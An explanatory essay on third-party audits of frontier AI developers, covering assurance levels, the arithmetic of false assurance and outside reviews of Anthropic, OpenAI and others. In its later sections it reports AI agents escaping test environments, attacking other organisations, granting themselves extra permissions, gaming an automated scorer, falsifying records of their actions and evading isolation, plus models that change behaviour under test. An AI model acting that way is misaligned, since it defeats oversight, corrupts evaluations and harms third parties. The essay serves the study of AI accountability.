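# Third-party audits of frontier AI developers and the risk of false assurance

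## What is an audit of an AI developer, and when does it give false assurance?

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer, an outside organisation checks the developer's safety claims, systems and working practices against a standard, using information that the public does not see. A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The auditor writes a report with a conclusion, which other people act on, mostly without seeing the evidence for it.

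The readers of an audit report on an AI developer include a bank that wants to build a product on the model, an investor weighing the developer's shares, an insurer pricing the harm the model might do, a regulator, and members of the public who carry part of the risk whether or not they use AI. Accountants call such readers the "intended users" of a report. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards for use around the world, including *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the general standard for assurance work outside financial accounts. Under that standard, a practitioner gathers evidence to raise the intended users' confidence in information for which somebody else is responsible. An audit gives false assurance when it raises their confidence on thin evidence.

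None of these readers can check for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for such audits written partly by staff of several organisations that might carry them out, explains why. Some of the evidence is dangerous to publish, because a full account of how a developer stops its model from helping with a biological weapon would also show people how to get round the safeguard. Some of it is commercially valuable. The public product may also be the wrong thing to examine, because a developer can keep its riskiest model for internal use or give certain customers a version with fewer restrictions. Even a reader who had all the documents would need a specialist to make sense of them.

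### Testing a model, checking a claim, auditing a company

People use the word "audit" for work of very different depth. Most outside reviews of AI developers so far have been model tests, in which an evaluator gives a model questions or tasks and records what it does. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got four and cut back what it examined. AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A test like this can show that a model gives useful answers to dangerous questions about viruses, but not whether anyone at OpenAI would hold back a release because of those answers.

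In verification, a reviewer tries to find out whether a company's claim is true. METR, another evaluation nonprofit, reviewed Anthropic's report assessing the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, a proposed scale for how much confidence an audit supports. A claim can pass such a review and still rest on the company's word if every document the reviewer reads comes from the company.

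To audit the organisation, an outsider also has to ask who can stop a release, how well the company guards its models against theft, which models it runs only internally, and whether staff follow the written procedures when a deadline is close. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees, which could make such an audit possible. To carry out an audit, Accenture would also need a standard to measure Anthropic against and a conclusion that outsiders could read.

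### How sure is the auditor?

Accountants distinguish between levels of assurance. Suppose a developer states that it ran its full set of biological-weapons tests on every model it released in the past year. An auditor who gives *reasonable assurance* has done enough work to reduce the risk of wrongly endorsing that statement to an acceptably low level, and concludes that the statement is accurate in all material respects. An auditor who gives *limited assurance* has done less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only that nothing has come to the auditor's attention that makes the auditor believe the statement is materially wrong.

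The IAASB attaches no percentage to reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) on its sustainability standard describes limited assurance as "substantially lower". Limited assurance work should still be likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". This threshold is slightly awkward for anyone worried about misplaced confidence, because it concerns the work's effect on users. It sets no minimum chance of catching a problem and leaves that to professional judgment.

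The negative wording is also easy to misread. An auditor can truthfully write "nothing came to our attention" after either a thorough search or a cursory one, so readers have to check the description of the work to see how hard the auditor looked, and many will not. The IAASB staff expect some investors to want as much confidence from assurance on sustainability reports as they get from audited accounts, because audited accounts are what they know. Readers of a report on an AI developer will probably carry over the same expectation.

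Some outside work provides no assurance in the accountants' sense. ISAE 3000 excludes consulting and "agreed-upon procedures", in which an outsider performs steps that the client has agreed to and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. Much model testing looks closer to agreed-upon procedures than to an audit.

Whether an auditor finds a false statement also depends on whether it was deliberate. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to audits of accounts for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, distinguishes fraud from error by intent. Suppose that, despite the developer's statement about biological-weapons tests, one model was released untested. If somebody forgot the test, the test log will have a gap, and an auditor who compares the log with the release dates will find it. If somebody senior wants to conceal the omission,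 the auditor may receive a falsified log that shows no gap.

The IAASB warns that audit procedures that are effective at detecting errors may fail to detect fraud. Fraud by management is harder to detect than fraud by other employees, because managers can alter records and override the controls that apply to their staff. Auditors must still obtain persuasive evidence, but these difficulties limit what an ordinary clean report (one that records no serious problem) can show, especially for AI developers, whose records are largely on their own computers. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that audits able to address deliberate deception by a developer were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The audits they thought achievable in the near term can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

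Most readers don't know these distinctions. Accountants call the result the *expectation gap*, the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor undertook to do. The accountants' association ACCA surveyed 11,000 members of the public for *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019). According to the trade publication The Accountant, 34% of them expected auditors always to detect and report any fraud, and 55% believed that auditors could prevent companies from failing. In the United Kingdom, only a quarter of respondents could correctly define what an auditor does. Financial audits are old and familiar, so it would be surprising if people understood audits of AI companies any better.

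ACCA divided the audit expectation gap into three parts, and the IAASB's 2020 discussion paper, *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements*, uses the same division. A knowledge gap exists when the public misunderstands what auditors do, a performance gap when auditors fail to do what their standards require, and an evolution gap when audits have not kept up with what the public needs from them. (The IAASB mostly confines the performance gap to cases where the requirement itself is unclear.) Each gap needs a different remedy. A plainer report may correct a misunderstanding, but it won't satisfy a reader who already understands that nobody looked for deception and thinks somebody should have. In audits of AI developers, the performance gap is hard to identify because the field has no settled standard for what an auditor must do.

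### False assurance

An audit gives false assurance when it makes readers more confident than its evidence justifies. This can happen even if the developer is as careful as it claims to be. A reader who believes the claim because of an audit that provided no evidence for it is right only by luck.

An honest audit can miss something without giving false assurance. An auditor might spend three weeks on one model's defences against misuse by hackers, find them sound, and state on the first page of its report that it examined only this model, for three weeks. If another of the company's models breaks into a hospital's network two months later, the auditor will have failed to foresee it, but will not have given false assurance to anyone who read that page. If the developer had issued a press release saying that independent auditors had confirmed the safety of its technology, however, readers of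 the press release would have far more confidence than three weeks' work on one model justifies, even though the report was accurate.

So the auditor may not be at fault. But stating an audit's limits is not always enough. Under ISAE 3000, if a practitioner cannot obtain the intended level of assurance and a qualified conclusion would not serve the readers, the practitioner must decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw. An auditor of an AI developer does not meet this requirement by accepting an audit that cannot support even a useful qualified conclusion and listing the gaps in an appendix.

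An audit can give false assurance if its scope is too narrow, as when the auditor examines the well-behaved flagship model and never hears of an internal one with wider permissions. It can also do so if verification is weak and the auditor accepts a representation (an unchecked statement from the company) instead of evidence that the company does not control. Advance notice can also cause false assurance, because a company that knows the date and subject of a visit has time to prepare for it. NPR reported that evaluators also worry about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it.

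Finally, an audit can give false assurance when the auditor lacks independence. Accenture supplies evaluators to Anthropic and, under a separate business relationship, promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it has a reason to keep relations with them "cordial" because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. Enron, the American company whose name became shorthand for audit failure, is a similar warning from financial auditing.

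These weaknesses reinforce one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who may lose future access has little power to insist on a wider scope or unannounced visits.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, several developers had admitted to serious incidents with their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Eastland's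 *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* describes a series of hacks by OpenAI agents, one of which targeted an Australian government website. It also cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, to have both an internal team and an outside assessor check that this monitoring works, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. This was a considerable change for the administration, whose former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

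Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties, names no auditors and sets no technical standard for what an auditor must test. Illinois had gone further in July with a law that will make independent audits compulsory.

The exact wording, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced at length, leaves companies a lot of room for interpretation. The outsider is to be an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could plausibly satisfy the clause without an audit of the whole organisation. The outsider is to assess whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", which makes the developer's own intentions the standard, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, nevertheless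 wrote the next day that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology.

On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines for hiring an external auditor (31 December 2026) and for having minimum internal standards for their controls in place (31 January 2027), according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are in place. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

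## How much should a clean report change a reader's mind?

Once the companies that signed the White House accord have hired their auditors, reports should follow, and many will probably record no serious problem. A bank or an investor who reads a clean report then has to decide how much safer the developer looks. They can work this out with Bayes' rule, a formula for how much evidence should change a belief, if they have some idea of how likely the report was to miss a problem. They can also use the rule to measure false assurance.

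### The arithmetic

Let $p$ be the chance, before the audit, that a developer has a serious problem. Let $c$ be the chance that this problem lies within the audit's scope, $d$ the chance that the auditor detects a problem that lies there, and $r$ the chance that a detected problem appears in the published report. An audit exposes a problem only if all three things happen, which has probability $c \times d \times r$, or $cdr$ for short. A developer with a problem therefore gets a clean report with probability $1 - cdr$. Assume also that auditors never raise false alarms, so that a developer without a problem always gets a clean report. Then

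$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{p(1-cdr)}{p(1-cdr) + (1-p)}$$

The probability that a developer with a clean report has a problem is the probability that a developer has a problem and still gets a clean report, divided by the overall probability of getting a clean report.

Suppose there are 1,000 developers and $p = 0.20$, so 200 of them have a serious problem. (The numbers here and below are illustrative, not estimates for real audits.) Each developer hires a weak auditor, with $c = 0.25$, $d = 0.6$ and $r = 0.9$. Only 50 of the 200 problems fall within the audits' scope. The auditors find 30 of those and include 27 in the published reports. The other 173 developers with a problem get clean reports, as do the 800 without one. A clean report therefore lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 20% to 17.8% (173 of 973).

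If the same developers hire a thorough auditor, with $c = 0.9$, $d = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, 180 problems lie within scope, and the auditor finds 144 and publishes them all. Of the 856 clean reports, 56 go to developers with a problem, so the risk falls to 6.5%.

A reader who mistakes the weak auditor's clean report for the thorough auditor's will put the risk at 6.5% when it is 17.8%. That error of 11 percentage points is the false assurance. Its size depends on the reader's estimate before seeing the report. Somebody who started at 50% would be wrong by more than 24 points, and somebody who started at 5% by less than 3.

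Halving the chance of detection has very different effects on the two audits:

| Audit | $c$ | $d$ | $r$ | Share of problems exposed | Risk after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 13.5% | 17.8% |
| Weak, $d$ halved | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.8% | 18.9% |
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 72% | 6.5% |
| Thorough, $d$ halved | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 36% | 13.8% |

The thorough audit loses more than half of its value, while the weak one had little value to begin with. Because the three chances multiply, halving $c$ or $r$ would have the same effect as halving $d$, and a high chance in one can't make up for a low chance in another. If the weak auditor detected everything within scope and published all of it, a clean report would still leave a risk of 15.8%.

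Even with competent evaluators, $d$ can fall by half. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, testers have to get it to perform near its best, which they call *elicitation*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that without good elicitation an evaluator may significantly underestimate what a model can do. A prompt that suits the model badly reveals little about how it would perform with a better one. An evaluator with four days instead of twenty will probably try fewer prompts, but a reader won't see any difference in how clean the result looks.

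The model is crude, but leaving out false alarms makes little difference. If auditors wrongly reported a problem at 10% of sound developers, the risk after a clean report from the thorough auditor would rise from 6.5% to 7.2%. A much more important limitation is that $c$ can differ greatly from the share of the company that the auditor examined. A developer that knows where its problems are and has a say in the audit's scope can make $c$ close to zero while the auditor examines nearly everything else.

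Audits are also less likely to detect deliberate deception than honest mistakes. Suppose the chance of detection, $d$, is 0.1 for deception, and a reader worried only about deception again starts at 20%. After a clean report from the thorough audit, that reader should still put the probability of deception at about 18%, which is higher than the weak audit's result for ordinary problems.

The formula can also give a clean report too little credit. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to fix some problems after the audit but before the report is published. If the auditor has checked the repair, leaving the problem out doesn't mislead the reader about the present risk. So $r$ should count only problems that remain.

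### When a bad report never appears

A developer might also suppress a bad report entirely. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why this ought to fail, using the example of a monopolist who sells boxes holding anything from 0 to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague or silent but may not lie. A seller with seven apples in the box won't label it "at least six", because "at least seven" is also true and fetches a better price. Buyers therefore take "at least six" to mean exactly six, and a blank label to mean an empty box. Every seller with something in the box does best to give the full number, a result economists call *unravelling*.

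Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who may conceal any of his data about a product but not falsify it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, so the salesman withholds nothing that matters. By the same reasoning, if everybody knows that an auditor has finished examining a developer, the developer gains nothing by withholding a bad report, because readers will assume the worst.

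But this works only if readers know that there is information to withhold. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", an assumption Milgrom acknowledged was extreme. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. One of his answers is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the more general point that unravelling stops when the audience is unsure whether the speaker knows the facts.

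Suppose a quarter of the 1,000 developers, picked at random, commission the thorough audit without announcing it. Of these 250, 50 have a serious problem, and the auditors find it in 36. Those 36 developers withhold their reports, and the rest publish clean ones. Outsiders can't distinguish the 36 from the 750 developers that never hired an auditor. Of these 786 silent developers, 186 have a serious problem, or 23.7%, so a developer's silence should raise a reader's estimate by less than four percentage points from the original 20%. If readers knew which developers had hired an auditor, they could identify all 36 with certainty.

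The White House accord helps a little, since readers will know that the signatories have promised to hire auditors. But the auditors have no deadline, so a company that has published nothing by the summer of 2027 may be withholding a bad report or may just have a slow auditor.

A developer can also commission several audits and publish the best. Suppose that every developer commissions three thorough audits, each with an independent 72% chance of exposing a problem, and publishes only one clean report. A developer with a problem then has a 63% chance of getting at least one clean report, and the risk that a developer with a published clean report has a problem is 13.5%, about twice the risk with a single audit. In a similar case that Milgrom covers, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the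 rest are no better than the worst of those. This buyer knows how many observations there were to choose from, but the reader of a single audit report may not know that there were other audits.

### Choosing the test

Even a developer that publishes everything can influence its readers through its choice of test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much influence such a choice can give, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses the investigation, but the law requires him to report its full outcome.

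If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody, and if he establishes the truth in every case, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent. Half of the people it incriminates are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and why the prosecutor chose this investigation.

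The same thing can happen with audits. Suppose that 80% of developers are safe, and that a corporate buyer wants to be 90% sure a developer is safe before she signs a contract. Without an audit, she buys from nobody. Out of 900 developers, 720 are safe and 180 are not. A perfect test would pass only the 720. A test that also passes 80 of the unsafe ones (44%) would still satisfy her, because 720 of the 800 that pass are safe, which is exactly 90%. The developers as a group would prefer this test to the perfect one, since 80 more of them could sell to her. In the terms used earlier, this audit has a $cdr$ of about 0.56, which would result from cutting the thorough audit's $c$ from 0.9 to 0.7.

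The test persuades this buyer without deceiving her. She knows how it works and sees the result, which the developer can neither alter nor hide, so she correctly concludes that a developer that passed is 90% likely to be safe. Kamenica (2019), in a review of the later research, restricts the term "Bayesian persuasion" to audiences like her, who understand where the information comes from and respond to it rationally. The benefit of the test goes to the developers, though, because at exactly 90% she is indifferent between buying and walking away. She would be deceived if she believed that only safe developers could pass, because she would then be certain that a developer that passed was safe, when the evidence supports only 90%.

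Her standards affect the test she gets. If she insisted on 95%, the test could pass only 21% of the unsafe developers. A buyer who accepts any certificate gives developers no reason to submit to a strict audit.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the side choosing the test doesn't yet know the truth. This suits an industry settling on a common standard better than a single developer that already knows which of its models misbehaves, because that developer's choice of test is a clue to what it knows. Their audience is also unusually well informed. They note that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, whereas in their simple model of lobbying, a lobbyist facing a rational politician would fund either a fully revealing study or none. Their possible explanations include that the intended audience is not fully rational and that lobbyists can't commit to leaving the results alone.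 Experiments are needed to test whether people who read audit reports behave like the judge.

### What a reader needs to know

A reader needs some idea of $c$, $d$ and $r$ to adjust for a weak audit. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to share enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. In practice, that means sharing different information for each of $c$, $d$ and $r$.

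To estimate $c$, the reader needs to know what the auditor examined and what it left out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give the reason for each exclusion, such as a shortage of time or a refusal of access. The reason matters because a refusal is more worrying than a shortage of time. The reader should also learn whether the auditor saw a full inventory of the developer's models, since an auditor can't report leaving out a model it didn't know existed.

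To judge $d$, a reader needs to know how long the auditor had, what access the developer gave and how hard the auditor tried. The International Network asks evaluators to record each change they make to their prompts or scoring during an evaluation, and its effect. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if somebody got round the safeguards. It also publishes details of the access it was given.

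The reader also needs to know what would have counted as a bad result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state at least whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For full credit, they must give the scores that would indicate each. A model that fails a very easy test probably lacks the capability, but failing a very hard test is much weaker evidence of that.

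All this still gives only a rough range for $d$. A second auditor with the same access could narrow it by repeating the work, because any problem that only the second auditor finds is one the first missed. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeating audits as a way to inspect auditors.

To estimate $r$, a reader needs to know who chose and paid the auditor, who could edit or delay the report, and whether the developer commissioned other audits. An auditor could settle part of this by announcing the audit, its questions and its criteria for success at the start. Medical researchers already register randomised trials before enrolling anyone, because the major journals won't consider the trials otherwise. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering AI evaluation protocols in advance. They also suggest that when a developer publishes only a summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair.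 SecureBio has gone further with some models, including GPT-5.5, by publishing its own report independently of the developer.

Older reports gave readers little of this. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside organisations. They gave each report 0 to 2 points per topic for how fully it disclosed the relevant facts, regardless of the quality of the evaluation. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators examined and 1.15 on how they did it. They averaged 0.35 on access and resources, where no report scored 2, and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid, where 17 of the 20 scored zero. From most of these reports, a reader could make a reasonable guess at $c$ and a poor one at $d$, but would have almost no basis for estimating $r$.

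## What have outside reviews of AI developers found?

Few of the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored described the reviewers' access in much detail. Since late 2025, some outside reviewers have seen far more of what goes on inside the companies and have published unflattering findings. Their reports are the best evidence that some voluntary reviews have substance, though they don't show that the typical review is good. Almost all of them come from METR, whose staff specialise in how AI agents misbehave, and a consulting firm with the same access might find less. Any review that a developer suppressed would also be missing from the public record.

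### Anthropic's evidence on automated research

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed the pilot report using an unredacted copy, a draft critique by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from the company's tests of its models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 fell below one of its autonomy thresholds. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

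Much of this evidence came from Anthropic's own files, but a reviewer can still find many problems by reading a company's documents closely. METR did this in its next review, published on 8 May 2026. It examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development (R&D), the risk that a model could take over researchers' work in some field and so help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR (2026) did not think the report supported that conclusion.

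Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer measure its limits. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and, in its argument, overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

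METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one. So a reader who trusted Anthropic's argument in February reached the right conclusion, but the argument didn't adequately support it.

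### Four developers at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a *rogue deployment*, in which agents run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. For an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw *chains of thought* (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

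METR combined its own test results with information from the companies, published documents, and the findings of a reviewer who had probed Anthropic's defences while embedded there. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the AI agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

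The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, agents had broken out of test environments, given themselves extra permissions, fabricated results and tried to cover their tracks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts the incidents by how far the agent overstepped its limits and how much it deceived people. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks agents completed without incident, and it can't be used to rank the companies. Still, the review found many problems even though all four developers took part voluntarily.

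METR acknowledged that the arrangement "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, which again raises the problem of unannounced audits. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A bank choosing between the four developers would therefore learn that they all had a problem, but would learn very little about which developer's problem was worst.

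### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, went to OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They planned to spend two days there, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI then invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, for a total of six days.

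METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed how a group of AI agents came to take part in an attack, using more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. Many were working on hacking exercises that an unintended flaw had made impossible to solve. They organised joint projects to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

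OpenAI reported in July, according to The Decoder's summary, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the exercises. METR found instead that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This is arguably worse for anyone who relies on tests of AI, because a stolen answer spoils only one exercise, while an agent that understands the scorer may be able to pass exercises it can't do. The agents had also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated contained small passages the agents had falsified.

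OpenAI arranged the second visit after the team's first report raised questions about how the company had assembled the data, and the third after a second report noted that the data were incomplete. Only on the third visit did the reviewers learn that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many of the others. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the report might have misdescribed how the agents were organised.

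Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, and METR wrote that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In a post quoted by Mother Jones, Greenblatt later described the output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The Mother Jones article, which was about OpenAI's November pilots with outside assessors, called the investigation "not exactly a complete study", which seems fair. The counts of messages and agents are probably good enough to show that this was a large, coordinated effort, but more detailed claims about what most agents were doing depend more heavily on the AI analysis. The charts of message types, for example, come from a classifier that the team described as especially unreliable at separating two of the categories.

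OpenAI also confined the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. Shortly after the attack, METR had called for investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months. In six days at OpenAI, the investigators produced a detailed account of what the agents did and how they reasoned about it, but left the question of causes mostly open.

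OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as the reviewers' 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis. But the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task, so their work is not an endorsement of it.

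The Straits Times article *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood had deep access to code, documents and some technical staff. They found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, but did not verify the company's later fixes.

### Two reviews of one risk report

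METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, with very different levels of access. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the danger that a model given important work would pursue aims its developer never intended. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) drew on a much larger investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October.

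| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Section | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Risks from automated R&D |
| Evidence from Anthropic | The internal version of the report | A private version of the report, internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
| View of the risk | Low, with doubts about the method | Low, but an early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative, in the accompanying assessment |

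The table's entry for the October verdict follows a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of the internal data behind the November review. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, surveys of how much AI helped each team, and records of which staff had contributed to progress. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

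The early-warning threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses the threshold only if it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly be due to AI doing the research rather than to, say, more computing power.

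In August Anthropic stated that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but someone who had only the report could have objected that "less than 2" was vague without being able to tell that the figure was almost exactly 2.

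Access clearly contributed to the sharper finding, and METR's account of how its own views changed supports this. In the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explained that a marked acceleration would ordinarily be surprising. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team's view of what might slow progress changed several times as they received more detailed information, and they were still not confident in it after 11 weeks. An investigation that ended after three weeks might have reported a different view.

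A comparison of the October and November reviews can't show how much of the difference was due to access, though. They examined different risks, and there may have been no comparably sharp finding to make about misalignment, however much Anthropic had shared. The November team also had far more time. Its verdict on the threshold concerned the models of 15 July, but by late October it had seen results from models that Anthropic finished training after July, so some of the apparent benefit of access may be hindsight.

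METR's review of the February risk report is a closer comparison because it also concerned automated R&D. METR had much less access in May, and its criticism was if anything harsher. That review had already identified the possibility that mattered in November, a large acceleration before full automation. A careful reader can tell that a company's argument is weak from the argument itself, but METR needed either its own tests of the model or the company's data to find out whether the conclusion was true. The comparison is still imperfect because Anthropic's models became much more capable between the two reviews. A cleaner experiment would give two teams the same question at the same time, with different access.

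The November findings are also hard for outsiders to check. METR estimated from benchmark scores that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reported this figure. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that one model, Mythos, came from an unusually large training run, which could have caused a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he put the speed-up at about 1.4. Rodriguez reports that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. That may well be right, but Ord can't examine the redacted evidence. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

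### What the developers changed

When METR published its May review, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February report, and it had also reviewed the planned changes. It published both reviews and recommended that readers use the original review, which assessed the report as METR first received it.

In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the research threshold. In early November, in the week METR published, Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reported. Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic agreed in a later filing that it had, citing the current pace and what it expected of its next models.

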